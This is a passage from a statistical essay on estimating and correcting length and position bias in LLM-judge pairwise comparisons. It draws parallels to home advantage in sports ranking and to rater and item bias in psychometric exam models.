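If length has the same effect on every answer, we can then apply c to answers that exist in only one form. In the earlier example of three answers, the short answer A leads the long answer B in quality by c − 0.3, and we could not tell from the votes whether this was positive. If a padded version of A beats the original 69% of the time, with the orders balanced and no position effect, c is 0.8 and A is better than B by 0.5 logits.

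Xu and colleagues tested the method on short overviews of the Moon. Each overview had six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The verbose form added an empty clause to every statement. Four LLM judges compared every text in a pool with every other, in both orders. The researchers analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each form and once with a single quality shared across forms.

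They used the profile likelihood to measure how much information the verdicts contain about c. The profile likelihood is the best fit at each fixed value of c after re-optimising all the other parameters. The table shows how much the log-likelihood varies, in nats (natural-log units), as c moves from one logit below its estimate to one logit above. Zero means that every value in that range fits equally well.

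| Contents | Comparisons per pool | Separate qualities | Shared qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

With separate qualities, the profile was flat in all 48 pools, even though the largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. With shared qualities, the best value of c makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst (a difference of 10.8 nats). If the profile is roughly parabolic and the verdicts are independent, the standard error of c is about 0.22 logits with 8 contents and 0.05 with 40.

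Most of this information comes from comparisons between different contents. A pool with 40 contents has only 80 comparisons between two forms of the same content. Each contributes at most an eighth of a nat at a distance of one logit, so they supply no more than 10 of the 172.7 nats. Comparisons between different contents help because the logit for verbose A against some answer D exceeds the logit for terse A against D by c.

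A prior on quality still affects the estimate of c, but through ordinary shrinkage, which fades as data accumulate. With 40 contents, a weak prior (λ = 0.2) moved c by 0.09 logits from its maximum-likelihood value, and the usual λ = 1 moved it by 0.30. With separate qualities, c has no maximum-likelihood value for the estimate to approach.

Directly comparing two forms of the same content may exaggerate c. The forms share nearly everything that makes a judge's impression vary, so in Thurstone's terms the judge's impressions of them are highly correlated and their difference has little noise. A judge with a slight preference for one form can then choose it almost every time. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are consistent with this. On the main benchmark, its fitted coefficient for elaboration was about 1 logit, which predicts that it would choose the elaborated form of the same content 73% of the time,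 but it chose that form every time. An estimate from those pairs alone would be infinite, so a sensible design also includes comparisons between different contents.

### Rewrites that change more than length

Paired rendering assumes that the rewrite changes only length. If it also changes quality, direct comparisons give

estimated c = true c + average change in quality

If one rewrite in five added content worth 1 logit and the rest added nothing, the estimate would be 0.2 too high.

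Xu and colleagues could largely rule this out because they added the same kind of empty clause to fixed statements. Rewriting ordinary text with a language model is less reliable. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 model-rewritten claims and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the original meaning. They often disagreed about which claims had changed, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

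Lengthening an answer is especially likely to add content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The verbose one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of jogging or cycling and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A judge who prefers the verbose answer may be rewarding the added advice rather than the length.

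Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, partly solved a problem in measuring what reward models respond to. They measured a feature's effect as the difference between the scores of two versions of a text, rather than from votes. But they noticed that a model asked to change one feature also tidied up others. In one test, they asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. One review full of typing errors scored −7.6, and the rewritten version scored −5.6, but only because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. They therefore had the text rewritten a second time, restoring the original feature, and compared the two rewrites. The second one also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was correctly zero.

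The method assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. Suppose a model shortens a long answer and then lengthens the result. A fact lost in the first step is missing from both rewrites, so its effect cancels, but a fact invented in the second step appears only in the longer rewrite, so its effect is counted as an effect of length.

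Even so, rewriting each answer twice is much better than comparing the average scores of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues found that the simple comparison gave much larger length effects than the rewrites did across several leading reward models. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

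Researchers can also check the rewrites. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a verifier model to decide whether an edited sentence states the same facts and whether its scope became broader or narrower. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared each of 250 padded answers with its original on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. Such ratings indicate the direction of any change in quality, but converting them to logits would require more data.

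### Anchor labels

An anchor label is a comparison whose correct answer comes from a trusted source, such as an expert. Because anchors provide information about quality itself, they can narrow down c even when every answer exists in only one form. In the three-answer example, B leads A by 0.3 in apparent quality. If an expert says A is better, c must be above 0.3. If a long answer leads a short one by 1.1 in another pair and the expert says the long one is better, c must be below 1.1. More anchors narrow the range further, provided the expert is right and c is the same for every pair.

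With enough anchors, a regression can estimate c by predicting the trusted verdicts from the judge's scores and the difference in length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fit a model of this kind to human labels. They assume that

LLM judge's score = β × human score + γ · covariates

where γ measures how the judge's response to features such as length departs from people's. They argue that corrections should remove only this departure if the goal is to agree with people. Suppose β is 1, and a hundred extra words add 0.4 logits to people's scores and 0.5 to the judge's. The judge is off by 0.1. Removing its whole preference for length would put it off by 0.4.

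This avoids having to decide whether length is part of quality, but the corrected judge keeps any biases of the human annotators. The same applies when the anchors are pairs that annotators rated as ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLM judges, when judges picked a winner in a pair that annotators had rated a tie, they chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. If the tied responses were equally good, the judges' preference for the longer one was ln(68.7/31.3) = 0.79 logits for a typical pair. If the annotators also favoured length, the longer responses in these pairs were slightly worse, so the judges' bias was larger than 0.79 logits.

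### A gate for the correction

Xu and colleagues use anchors to make a simpler decision about whether to correct for length at all. They fit the judge's verdicts with and without bias terms, obtain a few anchors from people or a stronger judge, and count how many each model ranks correctly. Their stated rule is to apply the correction only if the model with bias terms agrees with the anchors at least as well as the plain model does.

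The test of this gate used 100 random sets of anchors for each of 60 pools. Length was unrelated to quality in the "spurious" pools and was a real sign of quality in the "legitimate" ones. The table gives recall for the five best answers.

| Number of anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on, spurious pools | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction on, legitimate pools | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
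| False enables in 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, spurious pools | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

A false enable occurs when the gate turns on a correction it should have left off. None occurred with ten or more anchors, but this does not prove that the rate is zero. Repeated draws from one pool are not independent, so the sample size is 60 pools, not 6,000 decisions. If 6% of pools would produce a false enable, a sample of 60 would contain none about 2.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore give 6% as the upper limit of a 95% interval.

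The gate applies the correction conservatively and misses much of its benefit. With 40 anchors, recall on the spurious pools was 0.76 with the gate, 0.61 without correction, and 0.85 with the correction always on.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the rule as described. If the two models disagree about one pair in five, then five random anchors would include no disagreement about a third of the time. The models would then tie and the rule would turn the correction on, so false enables should be common with five anchors. The procedure that produced the table was probably stricter.

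Getting forty anchors from a strong LLM judge costs about $0.14, ten times as much as having GPT-4o-mini evaluate the pool. Reusing the decision for later pools lowers the cost per pool, but this is safe only if length and quality are related in the same way in those pools.

The gate also cannot help when both models are wrong. In the three-answer example, the plain model ranks B above A, and so does the correction, because it estimates c as 0.05 instead of 0.8. An anchor showing that A is better would contradict both rankings.

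### When correcting for length helps

Xu and colleagues corrected for length on LLMBar, SummEval and Nectar. Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. The LLMBar figures are the share of pairs where the result matches the human label, and the SummEval and Nectar figures are recall of the best answers.

| Data | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor (adversarial) | 0.58 | 0.86 |
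| LLMBar, Manual (adversarial) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The correction for LLMBar was a regression fitted to the human labels, using the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting. It therefore shows what is possible with human supervision, not what a model can learn from the judge's verdicts alone. The gain on Neighbor is less impressive than it looks because the human labels favour the longer answer in only 13% of those pairs, so always picking the shorter answer, without using the judge, would be right about 87% of the time.

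On SummEval and Nectar, the correction relied on the prior's assumption that length and quality are unrelated, which is false for SummEval. The loss on Nectar is harder to interpret because the GPT-4 rankings used as ground truth favor detail. If some of that preference is bias, the ground truth contains the bias that the correction is meant to remove.

In the simulations described earlier, correcting for length did more harm than good once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold. The table shows that threshold for different values of the true c and different numbers of answers, which Xu and colleagues varied one at a time from a baseline of c = 1 and 30 answers.

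| Setting | Correlation at which correcting starts to hurt |
|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 0.22 |
| c = 1, 30 answers (starting point) | 0.50 |
| c = 2 | 0.55 |
| c = 3 | 0.60 |
| 15 answers | 0.22 |
| 60 answers | 0.52 |

Changing the priors or the spread of quality mattered much less, and the crossing point stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. At a correlation of 0.4, correcting would help with 30 answers and hurt with 15. A developer cannot tell which row applies to a new task, because both c and the correlation depend on the true qualities, which cannot be determined from the votes.

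## What does sports ranking show?

In sport, the best-known nuisance attribute is the venue, which is far easier to handle than length. A football team plays some games at home and others away, and a chess player has white in some games and black in others. The advantage changes while the competitor stays the same, so a model can separate κ from strength.

### Home advantage

The *baseball* dataset from BradleyTerry2, discussed earlier, comes from Alan Agresti's textbook *Categorical Data Analysis* and covers games from 1987. The BradleyTerry2 guide estimates a home advantage of 0.302 logits, with a standard error of 0.131. This gives the home team a 57.5% chance of beating an equal opponent, with a 95% interval from 51% to 64% (0.05 to 0.56 logits). The data show that playing at home helps, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

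*How often does the best team win?* (2017) estimates the same quantity for the four main North American leagues. The last column converts each probability to logits.

| League | Home team beats an equal opponent | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 54.0% | 0.16 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 55.5% | 0.22 |
| American football (NFL) | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 62.0% | 0.49 |

The model can estimate home advantage even if the schedule is unbalanced. Suppose the home advantage κ is 0.3 logits, and play-offs are always held at the home of the stronger team, which is better by 0.5 logits. Home teams then win 69% of the time, and an estimate based only on that win rate would give a home advantage of 0.8 logits. If the same teams have also met at both venues during the season, the model can attribute 0.5 of those logits to strength.

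### The white pieces

Chess has a similar advantage for the player who moves first, and it also has many draws. Glickman analysed 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. Entrants played about eight games each, against opponents of widely varying strength. His model lets both the advantage of white and the tendency to draw change with s, the average strength of the two players:

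κ = (α₀ + α₁s)/2

ν = e^(β₀ + β₁s)

Here ν is the tie weight in Davidson's formula. The fitted values are α₀ = 0.363, α₁ = 0.037, β₀ = −0.471 and β₁ = 0.120. A strength of zero corresponds to a chess rating of 1500, and each unit of strength equals about 174 rating points. The table applies the fitted model to two equal players. The draw column omits white's advantage because it makes little difference there.

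| Strength of both players | Rating | White wins, if not a draw | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1500 | 54.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 1847 | 55.4% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 2195 | 56.4% | 33.5% |

Glickman's paper prints a draw probability of 48.9% for two players of strength 2, but his equation gives 28.4%. A win and a loss each have weight e² = 7.39, and a draw has weight e^(−0.471 + 1.120 × 2) = 5.87, so the probability of a draw is 5.87/20.64. The printed calculation multiplies 1.120 by 1 instead of 2, and gives wins and losses a weight of 1, which is correct only for players of strength zero. The lower figure is also more plausible. Glickman separately examined 19,453 games between chess masters whose ratings differed by at most 200 points, and 39% were draws. Players of strength 2, who are rated 1847, are well below master level and should draw less often.

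He compared six versions of the model using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures fit with a penalty for flexibility. Lower values are better, and analysts commonly treat a difference of two or three as meaningful.

| White's advantage | Constant tendency to draw | Tendency to draw varies with strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44,713 | 43,956 |
| Constant | 44,658 | 44,086 |
| Varies with strength | 44,553 | 43,821 |

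The full model has the best DIC, 837 points below that of the model with constant effects. Most of the gain comes from letting draws vary, which improves the DIC by 572 to 757 points in every row. The case for a growing white advantage is weaker. The 95% interval for α₁ runs from 0.000 to 0.074, which puts the estimate about two standard errors from zero. Such an estimate would normally improve the DIC by only a couple of points, but the reported improvement is 265.

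Some of the other DIC differences are odd too. When draws vary, adding a constant advantage for white makes the DIC worse by 130 points, although α₀ is nearly ten standard errors above zero. The software estimates the DIC's penalty by simulation, and the model has about 6,000 player strengths, so errors of a hundred points or more seem likely. The intervals for the parameters are probably a better guide. They support a constant advantage for white and a draw rate that rises with strength, but don't settle whether stronger players gain more from having white. In the masters' games, Glickman likewise found a clear trend for draws and an inconclusive one for white's advantage.

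### Several causes in one coefficient

Knowing κ precisely does not explain why home teams win more often. *The cauldron has cooled down* (Leitner, Daumann and colleagues, 2022) describes four possible causes: crowd support, the home players' familiarity with the ground, the visitors' travel, and rules that favour the host, such as the one in ice hockey that lets the home team make the last change of players before play restarts. In an ordinary season all four apply to the same team in every match, so their columns in the design matrix are identical and the results determine only the sum of their effects.

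During the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, football teams still travelled to each other's grounds but mostly played without spectators, which helped separate the effect of travel from the effect of the crowd. *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* (Sors, Grassi and colleagues, 2022) covers the top two divisions in England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. About 91% of the matches in its 2020–21 sample had no spectators, and the rest had small crowds.

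| Seasons | Home wins | Draws | Away wins | Home share of points | ln(home wins/away wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 to 2018–19 | 8,849 | 5,486 | 5,482 | 59.36% | 0.48 |
| 2020–21 | 1,592 | 1,065 | 1,241 | 54.95% | 0.25 |

The last column is a rough estimate of κ under Davidson's model, slightly too small because it ignores differences in strength. The estimate fell by about half when matches were played without crowds. Referees usually penalise visiting teams more than home teams, but Sors and colleagues found no significant evidence of this in 2020–21. They attribute the remaining home advantage to travel and familiarity.

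Other studies differ on the size of the drop. Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, also found that the bias in refereeing disappeared without spectators, but the fall in home advantage was not statistically significant. Leitner and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and scored their conclusions on a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means a strong reduction. The average score was 5.8.

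Most of the early studies had data only from the last part of the 2019–20 season, when some teams had harder fixtures left than others. *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic* (Konaka, 2021) therefore used paired comparisons to adjust for the schedule. Home advantage turned negative in Germany and did not change significantly in England.

Benz and Lopez (2020), in *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, fitted a model of goals separately to each of 17 leagues, adjusting for team strength. Home advantage fell in 11 leagues and rose in six. In Germany's top division, home teams scored 27% more goals before the pandemic than they would have away, and this advantage vanished during it. In Switzerland, the advantage rose from 20% to 44%.

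Benz and Lopez conclude that the effect of crowds varies between leagues, but their samples are small, with 58 to 198 matches per league after the break. The probabilities they report imply a standard error of about 0.1 for each league's change in home advantage, on their model's logarithmic scale. The estimated changes have a standard deviation of 0.14, so chance may account for about half of the variance between leagues. Averaged over all 17 leagues, the home advantage coefficient fell from 0.26 to 0.19, but the loss of crowds may not explain all of this fall, because teams had also gone months with little training.

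Higgs and Stavness (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of home advantage in North American professional sports*, point out that hockey and basketball held their 2020 play-offs in closed "bubbles", which removed travel and familiar surroundings as well as the crowd. Baseball and American football teams still travelled. Home advantage clearly fell in hockey and probably fell in basketball. It hardly changed in baseball, and in American football it had already been declining before the pandemic.

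Higgs and Stavness infer that travel and familiarity matter more to home advantage than the crowd does, although the leagues differ in many other ways. In hockey, the designated home team in the bubble still made the last change of players, yet its estimated advantage was probably below zero, which is some evidence that this rule contributes little.

A coefficient that combines several causes can be accurate for one season and wrong for the next if one of the causes disappears. The position effect on a voting site may similarly combine the effects of reading order and screen layout, so a redesign could change κ even if the voters stayed the same.

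### One home advantage or many

A model with a single κ gives every team the same home advantage, but Denver's basketball team may benefit more than others. *How often does the best team win?* estimates that Denver's home advantage is worth 1.68 more wins over 41 home games than the league average. Its chance of beating an equal opponent at home is therefore about 66%, compared with 62% for an average team. The suggested cause is altitude, which Denver's players are used to. But the estimate would also rise if visiting teams rested their best players in Denver.

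Other studies give less reason to model a separate home advantage for each team. *Functional Ratings in Sports* (2019) tested basketball data and found that the model needed a home-court term, worth about three points by the end of a game, but not a different one for each team. *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union* (2021) uses a single home effect because the teams in its competition play too few matches to support an extra parameter for each team.

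Liu, Battaglia and Wu (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on English Football Premier League*, gave ten football teams separate home and away strengths. They measured forecast accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Test season | One home advantage | Separate home advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.188 | 0.184 |
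| During the pandemic | 0.205 | 0.206 |

The separate home-advantage effects made almost no difference to the forecasts, and their estimates were unstable. Manchester United's estimated home advantage was 0.46 before the pandemic, −0.89 during it and 3.36 afterwards. The last estimate comes from nine home and nine away matches, which would give a standard error of nearly one logit even if the opponents' strengths were known exactly.

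An analyst who wants to estimate a league's home advantage can accidentally estimate a single team's instead. Benz and Lopez simulated football seasons with 20 teams to compare methods of estimating home advantage. A paired comparison model was wrong by 0.06 to 0.09 goals on average, and a linear regression by 0.38 to 0.55. They treat this as a reason to avoid linear regression, but their regression had separate home and away effects for each team. The constant in such a model is normally the home advantage of one reference team, which plays only 19 home matches and 19 away matches.

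If goal differences have a standard deviation of 1.65 around their expected values, the average error should be about 0.43 goals for one team's home advantage and 0.07 for an advantage shared by the whole league. The poor result could therefore come from estimating a separate home advantage for each team, rather than from linear regression itself.

*A comprehensive survey of the home advantage in American football* (2024) similarly warns about published figures. One earlier analysis reported a home advantage of 5.9 points, but its model had an intercept of −2.8, so a home team would beat an equal opponent by only 3.1 points. The survey also considers models in which home advantage follows a linear trend or takes a new value each season. A constant κ would average over any such change.

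### Covariates in forecasts

When every team has a free strength parameter, a fixed trait such as its budget cannot improve the fit, for the same reason that an answer's fixed length cannot. The trait may still improve forecasts when there are few results, by giving the model a better initial estimate of each team's strength.

Glickman fitted each model to his chess data twice, once with a prior centred on the players' existing ratings and once with the same prior for every player. For the full model, the DIC was 43,821 with the ratings and 53,686 without them. Even allowing for errors of several hundred points in the DIC, the ratings mattered far more than the treatment of draws and colours. The tournament uses a Swiss system, and the ratings should also limit the exaggerated spread of estimated strengths that such adaptive pairing can cause. Because a rating summarises a player's earlier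 games, it adds evidence about strength but not about any separate trait.

Liu and colleagues also tested a model that replaces free strengths with a covariate, a weighted average of the points each team won in its earlier home or away matches. Its Brier score was 0.232 before the pandemic, against 0.188 for free strengths with one home advantage. During the pandemic the scores were closer, at 0.212 and 0.205. The evidence is limited because each test season had only 90 matches and past points are a single covariate. A model with richer data may predict better. Liu and colleagues describe one by Schauberger and colleagues that used ball possession, passing and distance run, and competed successfully with bookmakers' forecasts.

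A covariate that improves forecasts should not always be removed from a ranking. Good teams often win by keeping the ball, so a ranking that subtracted the effect of possession would also subtract some of their ability. Changes in playing conditions are easier to interpret because including them does not require deciding what counts as ability. *A Bayesian Approach to Predict Football Matches with Changed Home Advantage* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how home advantage changed without spectators and used the result to improve machine-learning forecasts of later matches.

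### Height and length

Tall players give a basketball team an advantage both at home and away, so the team's strength parameter includes the effect of height. Sports statisticians have no reason to remove this effect, because strength in their models means the ability to win under the rules. They may use a lasting trait to explain strength, as the BradleyTerry2 guide does with the body length of lizards, but they do not ask whether the trait is really part of strength.

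Denver's altitude illustrates the difference between a condition of the match and a trait of the competitor. If altitude helps the team only in Denver, a model can separate its effect from the team's strength by using both home and away games. If living there also gives the players more stamina everywhere, the model counts that benefit as strength, and more games would not change this. Length raises the same problem in a model with one parameter per answer, because an answer has the same length in every comparison. The success of sports models with home advantage is therefore good evidence that such models can correct for presentation order, but little evidence that they can correct for length.

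The organisers of some sports decide that a lasting trait should not determine the winner. In boxing, for example, they use weight classes to match boxers of similar weight, rather than estimating the effect of weight and subtracting it from each boxer's record. Zarei and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared summaries of similar length.

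## What does psychometrics show?

Exam boards, unlike sports leagues, face unwanted influences that belong to the thing being judged. A script's handwriting is the same whoever reads it, just as an answer's length is, but handwriting should not affect the grade. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, attitudes and personality, has dealt with such influences for decades.

### Comparative judgement and its reliability

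In comparative judgement, examiners read two or more exam scripts and decide which is better overall, without adding up marks. A Bradley-Terry or similar model then estimates each script's quality from their decisions. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, describe using the method to replace ordinary marking and to check that a grade requires the same standard from one year to the next. An examiner's harshness cancels out because it applies equally to all the scripts being compared, but a preference for neat handwriting does not, because it favours the neater script.

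Exam researchers usually judge the quality of the results by their scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of estimated qualities − error variance) / variance of estimated qualities

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, investigated what this number means. They used 26 groups of assessors, whose results had an average reliability of 0.80. They split each group in half in up to 1,000 ways, fitted a separate scale to each half's decisions and correlated the two scales. The reliability was a good guide to this correlation, so it indicates how well a similar group of assessors would agree with the first. They also tried to interpret it as a correlation with the truth, with mixed results. However, they used the whole group's scale as the truth, and that scale would include any bias the group shared.

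A shared bias can raise the reliability. Suppose the scripts' true qualities have a variance of 1 and the error variance is 0.25, which gives a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.80. Then suppose every judge adds one logit to neat scripts, half the scripts are neat, and neatness is unrelated to quality. The variance of apparent quality rises to 1.25. If the error variance stays the same, the reliability rises to 1.25/1.50 = 0.83, although the ranking has become less accurate.

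*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* examines some advocates' claim that expert judges make comparative judgement valid by definition, and finds the published arguments incomplete and inconsistent. An experiment can test whether experts respond to irrelevant features.

### Changing one feature of a script

*The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* (Bramley, 2012) reports such an experiment, first presented in 2009. Bramley took 40 scripts from a chemistry exam for 16-year-olds and made a second version of each that differed in one feature but deserved the same total mark. A volunteer copied out both versions so that the handwriting matched. Six senior examiners then ranked all 80 scripts in packs of four. They did not know that the scripts came in pairs, and Bramley randomised which version each examiner saw first.

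Each feature had ten pairs of scripts. The table gives the average gain in perceived quality. Bramley converted logits to marks at about 2.5 marks per logit, based on how the scripts' estimated qualities related to their official marks out of 60.

| Change | Gain in logits | Standard error | Gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Wrong answers in place of blanks | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
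| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| More marks from "good chemistry" questions | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.6 |

The last two features count as nuisances here only because the exam's rules give every mark the same weight. An examiner might still reasonably think that a candidate who solves hard problems and slips on easy ones is the better chemist.

Bramley found that blanks made an exam script look worse than wrong answers did, although both earn no marks. He could not have predicted this effect from the examiners' opinions, because two thought that blanks gave a worse impression and two thought the opposite. The reliability statistic, at 0.98, did not reveal it either.

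These standard errors are probably too small, because they don't account for variation in the effect between scripts. Bramley's test shows that this variation was larger than expected by chance for blanks. A common adjustment raises the standard error for blanks from 0.29 to about 0.44, which leaves the effect just under two standard errors from zero.

A second experiment found much the same effect. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) had ten examiners rank packs of four scripts from a physical education exam. The researchers altered ten scripts for each of four features, and each examiner saw only one version of any script. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

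| Change | Effect in logits | 95% interval | p-value | Effect in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neater appearance | 0.19 | −1.28 to 1.66 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| More legible handwriting | 0.93 | −0.02 to 1.88 | 0.054 | 4.7 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | 0.25 | −0.45 to 0.95 | 0.444 | 1.3 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | 0.026 | −5.2 |

With four tests, there is a 19% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. The result for blanks is more convincing than that suggests because it repeats Bramley's and came from examiners who read carefully. Leech and Chambers report that nine of the ten examiners evaluated nearly every question while a researcher watched, and that three added up marks despite instructions not to.

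The results for neatness and spelling are much less informative. Chambers and Cunningham say there is strong evidence that spelling and grammar have no effect, but their interval includes a gain of nearly a logit, or almost five marks. The interval for neatness is even wider. Both experiments estimated a gain of slightly more than one mark, but neither was large enough to distinguish that gain from zero.

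The handwriting result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers chose scripts that were hard to read, and one examiner said of an answer, "I think it might say hamstrings." A lower rank may therefore reflect correct content that the examiner could not read, as well as irritation with the writing. Another examiner admitted that neat writing made a good impression in itself. The experiment measures the combined effect of legibility and examiners' reactions to the writing's appearance, and an exam board might want to remove only the effect of those reactions.

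Blanks lowered a script's estimated quality by about the same number of logits in the two experiments, but this was equivalent to 2.1 marks in one and 5.2 in the other. The equivalents can differ because the number of marks in a logit depends on how consistent the judges are. The scripts covered almost the same range of marks in both studies, but their estimated qualities were about twice as spread out in Bramley's, so each logit there represented fewer marks. A bias coefficient in logits from one panel of judges can therefore be badly wrong for another panel, even if tidiness sways both panels by the same number of marks.

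Chambers and Cunningham suggest leaving out scripts with many blanks or illegible writing, or choosing scripts that are typical of others with the same mark. They also recommend training, but warn that examiners told about a bias may overcompensate. They do not propose subtracting a coefficient for blanks or handwriting.

### Questions that favour one group

Test designers look for a related bias in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it favours one group of people over another group of equal ability. A mathematics problem about cricket, for instance, may be easier for pupils who know the game. A difference in the groups' success rates does not establish this, because one group may be better at mathematics. In the simplest model,

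logit P(correct answer to question j) = θ − b_j + δ_j g

where θ is the person's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, g is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for everyone else, and δ_j is the question's bias in the group's favour.

This model has the same flat direction as the model for length, because group membership is a fixed attribute of a person, just as length is a fixed attribute of an answer. If we add half a logit to the ability of everyone in the group and subtract half a logit from every δ_j, all the probabilities stay the same.

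The usual solution is to choose anchor items, questions the analyst assumes are fair to both groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five questions in which the first three are fair. The table shows what happens if the analyst wrongly chooses the fifth as the anchor.

| | Bias of question 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Error in group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
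| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Question 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The fair questions now appear biased against the group, and the group appears more able than it is. Both rows fit the answers equally well. They agree only on differences between questions, such as question 5 favouring the group by 0.8 logits more than question 1 does. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2015) therefore tests pairs of questions, because the data determine only the questions' relative difficulties. Such a test can show that two questions treat the groups differently, but not which of them is unfair.

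The same reasoning applies to annotators with different tastes for length. From votes on a shared set of answers, a developer can learn that one annotator's c is 0.3 higher than another's, but not whether the two values are 0.3 and 0 or 0.8 and 0.5. If the developer somehow knew that one annotator ignored length, they could use that annotator as the anchor, with c equal to 0, and calculate everyone else's c from the differences.

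When no anchor is available, the analyst can assume that most questions are fair. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the version of the model with the smallest total absolute bias. If all the questions distinguish strong candidates from weak ones equally well, this is equivalent to setting the median bias to zero. In the example above, the median bias is already zero, so the rule gives the correct answer.

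The rule always works in this case if more than half the questions are fair. It can also work when most are unfair, provided the biases go in both directions. For example, the median of −0.6, −0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 is zero. But the median of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.5, so the rule treats the third question as fair and overstates the group's ability by half a logit. It would fail in the same way if nearly all annotators preferred longer answers, because it would set the typical annotator's preference to zero.

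The assumption is more reasonable for exams, where test designers hope to find a few faulty questions and revise or drop them. But Wallin and Huang warn that DIF does not prove a question unfair. The two groups may differ in a skill that the test is meant to measure but the model leaves out, so someone has to inspect the question.

### Harsh and lenient raters

When examiners give grades instead of comparing scripts, their severity no longer cancels. Many-facet Rasch models estimate it. For a candidate of ability θ, a marking criterion of difficulty β and a rater of severity α,

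ln(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − β − α − τ_k

where τ_k is how hard it is to move up from grade k − 1 to grade k.

In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009), Thomas Eckes applied this model to German essays by 307 candidates, which 18 trained raters graded on a four-level scale. The raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. If an average rater would be equally likely to give an essay either of two neighbouring grades, the harshest rater, choosing between the same two, would give the higher one 8% of the time and the most lenient rater 90% of the time. The model corrects for this by estimating the grade each candidate would have received from a rater of average severity.

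The correction depends on raters grading some of the same essays. Two raters graded each essay, and one rater also graded two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, which linked all the raters directly or indirectly. If each rater had graded a separate set of candidates, low grades could have meant either a harsh rater or weak candidates.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page from the manual for the Facets software, describes a similar case in which some candidates do only task X, the others do only task Y, and those who do X get lower scores. It suggests two ways to resolve this after the data are in. The analyst can assume that the tasks are equally hard, so that a 1-logit gap means the X group is 1 logit weaker, or that the groups are equally able, so that the same gap means task X is 1 logit harder. The manual advises trying both. If data collection is still under way, it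 is better to have some candidates do both tasks.

These options have close counterparts for length. Assuming the tasks are equally hard is like setting c to zero, and assuming the groups are equally able is like assuming long answers are no better than short ones. Having candidates do both tasks is like paired rendering. The manual also warns against giving John both an individual ability and a separate effect for being male, which creates the same flat direction. For analysts who insist on a gender effect, it suggests making men and women equally able on average, a convention like Fan and colleagues' rule.

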